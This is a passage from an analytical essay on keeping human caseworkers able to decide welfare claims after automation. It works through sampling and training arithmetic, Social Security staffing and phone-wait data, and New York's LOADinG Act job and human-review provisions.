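The true rate is then probably between 4.2 and 5.8 percent, or about 3,600 to 4,900 wrong decisions among 85,000 automated claims a year.

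When a caseworker and the software disagree, either may be wrong. If caseworkers make mistakes in 3 percent of claims, and seldom in the same ones as the software, the two will disagree in nearly 8 percent. Someone senior has to settle these disagreements, about 240 a year. At 1.5 hours each, this takes 360 hours, or about a quarter of a full-time post.

The agency would not have to wait a year to detect a serious fault. In Michigan, reviewers later reversed 85 percent of the fraud findings that software had made alone and nobody had appealed. If staff had properly investigated a random 60 of these findings, they would have expected to reverse about 51. The software kept making findings on its own for 22 months. A finance ministry might fund three posts to catch such a fault even if it wouldn't fund them to prepare for an outage.

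### Choosing the claims and the people

Random selection gives the fairest picture of the software's errors, but it may give caseworkers too little variety. If one kind of claim makes up 1 percent of the total, the reserves will together see 0.6 such claims a week, so each caseworker will get one about every 25 weeks. The agency could instead divide claims into types and choose a set number from each at random, which is called stratified selection.

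The agency then has to weight the results. Suppose casual workers make 10 percent of claims and the software gets 14 percent of theirs wrong, compared with 4 percent of everyone else's. The overall error rate is (0.10 × 14) + (0.90 × 4) = 5 percent. If casual workers make up half the sample, an unweighted average would give 9 percent. A reasonable compromise might be to choose 45 of the 60 claims at random and use the other 15 for kinds of claim that a caseworker has not seen for a while. The error estimate would use only the random claims, so it would be a little less precise.

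Caseworkers should decide before they see the software's answer, partly to avoid automation bias and partly because checking an answer exercises different skills from finding one. The German officials could see the software's flags and did little beyond responding to them. The agency can still run the software in the background, but it should hide the flags as well as the answer. If caseworkers see a note such as "check employer's wage report", they don't have to work out for themselves what to check.

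Feedback should follow within days, while the caseworker still remembers the claim. Without it, someone who misreads a rule will repeat the mistake four times a week. If her decision matches the software's, she can see that at once, but if they differ, she needs the senior caseworker's reasons.

The agency could give all 60 claims to three full-time specialists at the same cost, and they would probably decide them faster and better. But only those three would stay in practice. The agency could also rotate the reserves, with three doing casework for a full week while the other 12 do their normal jobs. Each person would then decide 20 claims every fifth week. This would be easier to schedule and closer to the conditions of an outage, but people could forget what they had learned in the four weeks between turns. The agency would need to test which arrangement preserves skill better.

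New staff need more practice than experienced staff need to maintain their skill. At four claims a week, a recruit would take 50 weeks to decide 200 claims, which a full-time caseworker does in ten weeks. It would be better to start recruits with several weeks of supervised casework and move them to four claims a week only when they can decide ordinary claims alone.

Practice also has to vary. In the simulator study, pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings during their regular training handled the faults no better than the other pilots, possibly because they had rehearsed only a few familiar ones. An agency that always gives its reserve staff simple claims from salaried workers could likewise find that the practice doesn't help them with unusual claims.

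### People whose claims take longer

Claimants in the manual share did not ask for a slower decision, and it would be unfair to make them wait to train staff. The agency can prevent most of this harm by running the software on their claims immediately and paying any claim the software approves. A caseworker then decides each claim without seeing the software's result. If the caseworker concludes that the claimant was not entitled to the money, the agency could correct future payments but let an honest claimant keep what it has already paid.

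If the software would refuse a claim, the agency should hold the refusal until the caseworker has decided, for perhaps three working days at most. This short wait is reasonable because it may prevent a wrongful refusal. A person with no money for food should get an emergency payment in the meantime. The manual share should include urgent claims, even though leaving them out would be simpler, because the reserves need practice at the claims they would have to decide first in an outage.

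Some claimants will also face closer questioning than they would have under the automated process. Random selection spreads this burden evenly. Stratified selection puts more of it on people with unusual claims, such as casual workers, so the agency should publish which groups it selects more often and why.

Reserve caseworkers could practice on copies of old claims without affecting anyone. The agency would already know the right answers, and it could include rare problems on purpose. But an old file can't show whether a caseworker would have phoned the employer, or what the employer would have told her. People may also take less care when no real claimant depends on the result. Old claims are probably best used to supplement live cases, especially for recruits.

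### Would four claims a week be enough?

Four claims a week is an assumption, chosen to give a caseworker nearly one ordinary claim every working day and leave four fifths of her time for her other job. The pilot studies show that unpractised skills fade but do not give a safe minimum, and the Polish doctors' results suggest that a few unassisted cases a week may not be enough.

A randomised trial could test whether deciding some cases by hand preserves skill. An agency would take caseworkers who can already decide claims by hand and measure their speed and accuracy without the software. It would then randomly assign them to decide zero, four or eight ordinary claims a week by hand. After six months and again after a year, they would all spend two days deciding the same set of claims without the software. Senior caseworkers who didn't know which group anyone belonged to would mark the answers.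 If the group with four claims kept its speed and accuracy while the group with none slowed down, that would be some evidence for the quota. If only the group with eight kept its speed and accuracy, the imaginary agency would need six posts instead of three.

The trial would need far more people than the agency's 15 reserves. Researchers need about 64 people in each of the three groups, or 192 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. A large national agency could run a trial of this size alone, and smaller ones could run it together. In the meantime, an agency could start with four, repeat its outage exercise every few months, and increase the number if the reserves finish fewer claims than before.

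## Are there enough staff to provide the human alternative?

The US Social Security Administration now has more staff answering phones and fewer deciding claims than before the 2025 staff cuts. It answers calls faster, but nobody has published how many claims its staff could decide without software. Agencies that automate often lose the ability to decide cases without software, because they pay for it with savings on staff.

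### Why reserves get cut

Suppose a caseworker at the imaginary benefits agency costs $80,000 a year, including pension and office space. Cutting the staff from 100 caseworkers to 15 saves 85 × $80,000 = $6.8 million a year, and the agency probably bought the software because it expected that saving. Each caseworker it keeps in reserve reduces the saving by $80,000 a year.

Now suppose a manager asks to keep 15 full-time caseworkers in reserve, and that the software stops for two weeks once in ten years:

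- Cost of the reserve over ten years: 15 × $80,000 × 10 = $12 million
- Extra claims decided during the stoppage: 15 × 20 × 2 = 600
- Cost per claim: $12 million ÷ 600 = $20,000

A finance ministry would be right to reject a reserve of 15 people who had nothing else to do. The reserve is much easier to defend if its members have other jobs and stay in practice by handling a share of cases manually, which needed only three full-time posts.

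If the ministry refuses even that, the agency visibly saves money every year. When the software stops, the people waiting for money bear the losses, and the manager who cut the staff may already have left. If one of those people is evicted, the tenant, the landlord and perhaps a homeless shelter bear the cost, which doesn't appear in the agency's accounts.

### Who left Social Security, and who moved

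Staffing at the SSA, which pays retirement and disability benefits, fell 15 percent from 58,409 in September 2024 to 49,683 in February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration (SSA) Staffing Levels* (2026). The agency last had so few employees in the 1960s. Most of those who left in 2025 accepted incentives to leave, so the agency had limited control over which skills it lost.

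The cuts were uneven:

| Full-time equivalent staff | 2024 | 2026 (estimate) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National phone centres | 3,947 | 5,231 | +33% |
| Field offices | 26,839 | 24,966 | −7% |
| Processing centres and central operations | 9,214 | 7,268 | −21% |
| Hearings on disability appeals | 7,512 | 6,764 | −10% |
| State agencies that decide disability claims | 13,424 | 12,226 | −9% |

The SSA also reorganised in 2025, so some of these changes may come from listing teams under different headings. But the growth in the phone centres fits other reports. By June 2026 the agency had reassigned more than 2,000 employees from claims processing and field offices to its national phone line, according to Federal News Network's *Social Security chief touts customer service metrics* (2026).

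Jessica LaPointe, president of the staff union AFGE Council 220, described the phone line as "triage" and argued that field-office representatives "actually clear work", according to MS NOW's *How DOGE's reckless cuts created chaos at the Social Security Administration*. She has an interest in more hiring, but her distinction is useful. A caller asking about a delayed claim may reach a person sooner because fewer people are working on the claim.

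### How long callers wait for a person

Callers to the Social Security Administration's (SSA) national number can use automated services at any hour or ask for an employee on weekdays. Automated menus confirm a benefit or report the status of a claim, and a chatbot answers 74 common questions. These tools do not decide claims. Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in the 2025 financial year, up from about 300,000 the year before, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025).

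If the estimated wait for an employee is longer than five minutes, the system offers to call the person back. The agency cancels callbacks it has not made by the end of the day, so those people have to call again.

The Social Security Administration's main published measure of phone waits, the average speed of answer, is a poor guide to how soon a caller will speak to a person, because it counts people who accept the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. In June 2025 this average was 13.3 minutes, while callers who stayed on hold waited 64.5 minutes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). The inspector general's auditors found the published figures accurate, and Commissioner Frank Bisignano defends the method as standard in the industry.

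The audit gives enough data to estimate that for the 2025 financial year. Employees handled 33.1 million calls, with an average speed of answer of 15 minutes. Of those callers, 23.8 million received a callback, after an average wait of 108.6 minutes:

15 + (23.8 × 108.6 ÷ 33.1) = 93 minutes from asking for a person to speaking to one.

The 93-minute figure overstates the nuisance, because waiting for a callback is less unpleasant than waiting on hold. But it excludes about 25 million calls that ended without service because the caller gave up, missed the callback or got a busy message, or because the agency never called back. Employees handled about 57 percent of the calls that either reached them or ended without service. The share of people who eventually got through was probably higher, since many would have tried again.

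Waits have since fallen. The SSA reports an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes for the 2026 financial year, with automation handling 40 percent of calls and no busy messages in the last six months (*Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, 2026). The agency calls this an almost 80 percent improvement on the 2024 average of 28 minutes. In June, Bisignano claimed 89 percent by using the average from the worst month of 2024, 42 minutes, as the baseline. The average had already fallen to 12 minutes by September 2024, before the cuts, so a fairer estimate is that waits have roughly halved since then.

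### Did automation free staff for hard cases?

Governments often argue that software can handle the simple work and leave staff more time for difficult cases. Bisignano made a related argument to Congress, saying that the agency was doing more with fewer employees and had "the right amount of staff in the right places".

The phone figures partly support him. Between October 2024 and June 2025, the number of phone staff fell by 13 percent and the number of callers served rose by 5 percent, yet the average speed of answer rose only slightly, from 12.7 to 13.3 minutes. Automation probably made up for the missing staff. But the average then fell to 7.5 minutes when the agency began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the phones in July 2025.

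Those employees do no field-office work on days when they answer the national line. The agency told the auditors it had found no major problems in field offices from this, but the auditors did not verify this. Claims staff would not have to help with the phones if automation were freeing staff for hard cases.

The figures for claims are better than this would suggest. The SSA reports that productivity rose by 10 percent in 2025 and 8 percent in 2026. If this means work completed per employee, it can be combined with the fall in full-time equivalent staff from 57,998 to 51,205:

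1.10 × 1.08 × (51,205 ÷ 57,998) = 1.05, or about 5 percent more work than in 2024.

That is consistent with the agency's claim to have reduced its backlogs. It reports that the average initial disability claim took 40 days (17 percent) less than in 2024, which implies a wait of about 195 days. Officials also say that waits for disability hearings, the main form of post-decision review, fell 40 percent, according to Financial Express' *Social Security Administration touts faster service despite losing 7,100 workers; advocates disagree*.

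The size of the remaining backlog is less clear. Around the middle of 2026, Bisignano told Congress that the backlog of initial disability claims had fallen by more than 30 percent, from nearly 1.3 million to 853,000, according to GovCIO's *SSA Cuts Wait Times, Claims Backlog Through Tech Modernization*. In October the agency reported a 23 percent reduction. It may have used a different starting point, or the backlog may have grown over the summer.

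These averages don't separate hard cases from easy ones. Researchers from three universities interviewed 52 representatives who help people claim disability benefits. According to Financial Express, the representatives described stuck cases ("in purgatory", as one paralegal put it), missing paperwork and the loss of experienced employees who used to solve complicated problems.

People who do this job see a disproportionate number of claims that have gone wrong, so the interviews can't show how common the problem is. But the interviews are consistent with the agency's figures, because average processing time can fall while the hardest tenth of claims take longer. The agency could settle much of this by publishing how many claims have waited more than a year, and why.

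The reassigned employees could go back to claims, like Trelleborg's caseworkers who moved to job support. But if a claims system failed, more people would ring to ask about their money, and the agency would need the same 2,000 employees to answer calls and process claims. The agency also expects to shrink further. In 2026 it planned to fill 1,000 posts but, according to the union, expected to lose 2,000 people.

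### "Untenable"

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back.

Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, disagreed. He favoured keeping humans in the loop because of AI's threat to security. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, because the adult remains responsible for what happens.

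Both were talking about AI tools in general, mainly about IT security, and neither was announcing a policy on benefit decisions. The Department of Agriculture also runs the food-benefits programme, but Rojas's remark does not change the law that requires public employees to determine eligibility for it, or exempt his department from the federal rules on high-impact AI.

Rojas would give the tools minimal privileges, monitor the networks continuously, and let the tools run without a person only where an agency had analysed its risks well. These sensible fail-safes might stop a tool from deleting a database, but they would not help a claimant whom the tool had wrongly refused, because a network monitor can't decide a claim.

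His remark is still useful evidence because officials seldom admit in public that they lack the staff for human oversight. An agency in this position could report the shortage and delay the system, or it could assign a nominal reviewer who has five minutes per case.

### New York's LOADinG Act

Some laws protect public employees' jobs directly. New York's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act, began in 2023 as an accountability bill with no employment provisions. Its sponsor added them in June 2024, three days before it passed, according to the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*. The institute is a conservative think tank that opposes the act's job protections, but its history of the amendments largely matches the bill texts.

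The original act barred state agencies from using automated systems for certain purposes, including anything with a material effect on a person's rights or welfare, without "continued and operational meaningful human review", according to the text published by the New York State Senate. It also barred agencies from using such systems in a way that displaced employees or transferred their existing duties to software. The legislature has since revised it three times:

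| Law signed | Human review | Bar on displacing staff or transferring their existing duties |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Required, with a delayed start | State agencies |
| February 2025 | Repealed | State agencies |
| December 2025 | Partly restored, with a delayed start | Extended to school districts and public universities |
| February 2026 | Repealed again | Extended to counties, cities, towns and villages |

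New York twice enacted a human review requirement and repealed it before any agency had to comply. Sponsors of the first revision considered some of the original provisions unnecessarily burdensome. The negotiations were private, so it isn't known why the job protections survived and the human review did not. Claimants, who would have benefited from the review, are much less organised than the unions that lobbied for the job protections.

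Under the amendment published by the New York State Senate (2026), the job protections also expire on 1 July 2028 unless the legislature renews them.

There is little evidence yet of their effects. The Manhattan Institute searched court rulings and the decisions of the state's public-employment board and found no formal dispute under the act, though such complaints often stay private for a year or more. It predicts that cautious managers will keep AI out of most casework, making services slower and more expensive. This is plausible, and claimants would bear some of the harm. But the institute cites no New York agency that has dropped a useful system because of the act.

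In September 2025 a union in Nassau County complained that the district attorney's office had used automated systems for case-input work that its members used to do, which reduced their overtime. Because the act did not yet cover counties, the union relied on bargaining law, objecting that the office had not negotiated the change. Its local president insisted that AI could not replace anyone now doing the work. If the office had to give the work back, employees would stay in practice at entering cases. A negotiated settlement might instead let the office keep using the software in return for compensation.

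### Does protecting jobs protect the ability to decide?

The ban on transferring duties to software protects an agency's ability to decide claims manually better than the ban on displacing staff, because caseworkers who keep deciding claims stay in practice. If an agency only has to keep caseworkers employed, it can give their claims to software and assign them other work.

Suppose the imaginary agency automates under a rule of the second kind. Its software takes over 1,700 claims a week, 15 caseworkers go on deciding the rest, and the other 85 move to different jobs. A fifth of those 85 leave each year without being replaced, and the others, out of practice, could decide 12 claims a week each:

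- After two years: 85 × 0.8² = 54 people, who could decide 648 claims. With the 300 that the 15 caseworkers decide, that makes 948, or 47 percent of the normal load.
- After five years: 85 × 0.8⁵ = 28 people, who could decide 336 claims. The total is 636, or 32 percent.

No one loses a job, yet the agency loses two thirds of its manual capacity in five years.

New York's bar on transferring duties would prevent this plan, but it has gaps. It applies only to an "artificial intelligence system", and state law excludes basic automation and systems that follow pre-recorded rules from that term. An agency could therefore replace caseworkers with a fixed-rule program like Michigan's MiDAS without breaching the bar. The legislature also deleted an original ban on giving software future duties that employees would ordinarily perform. If New York created a new benefit in 2027, AI could arguably decide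 every claim from the first day, so no caseworker would have learned how to decide those claims.

It is also uncertain when a duty has been transferred. If AI recommends an answer and a caseworker approves it in five minutes, the caseworker arguably still performs the duty. Because the human-review requirement was repealed, the act doesn't require the agency to make that approval meaningful.

The LOADinG Act also does not require an agency to replace people who leave. The Social Security staff cuts came mostly through voluntary departures, and the agency did not have to show that software had replaced anyone, so a federal version of the act would probably not have prevented them.
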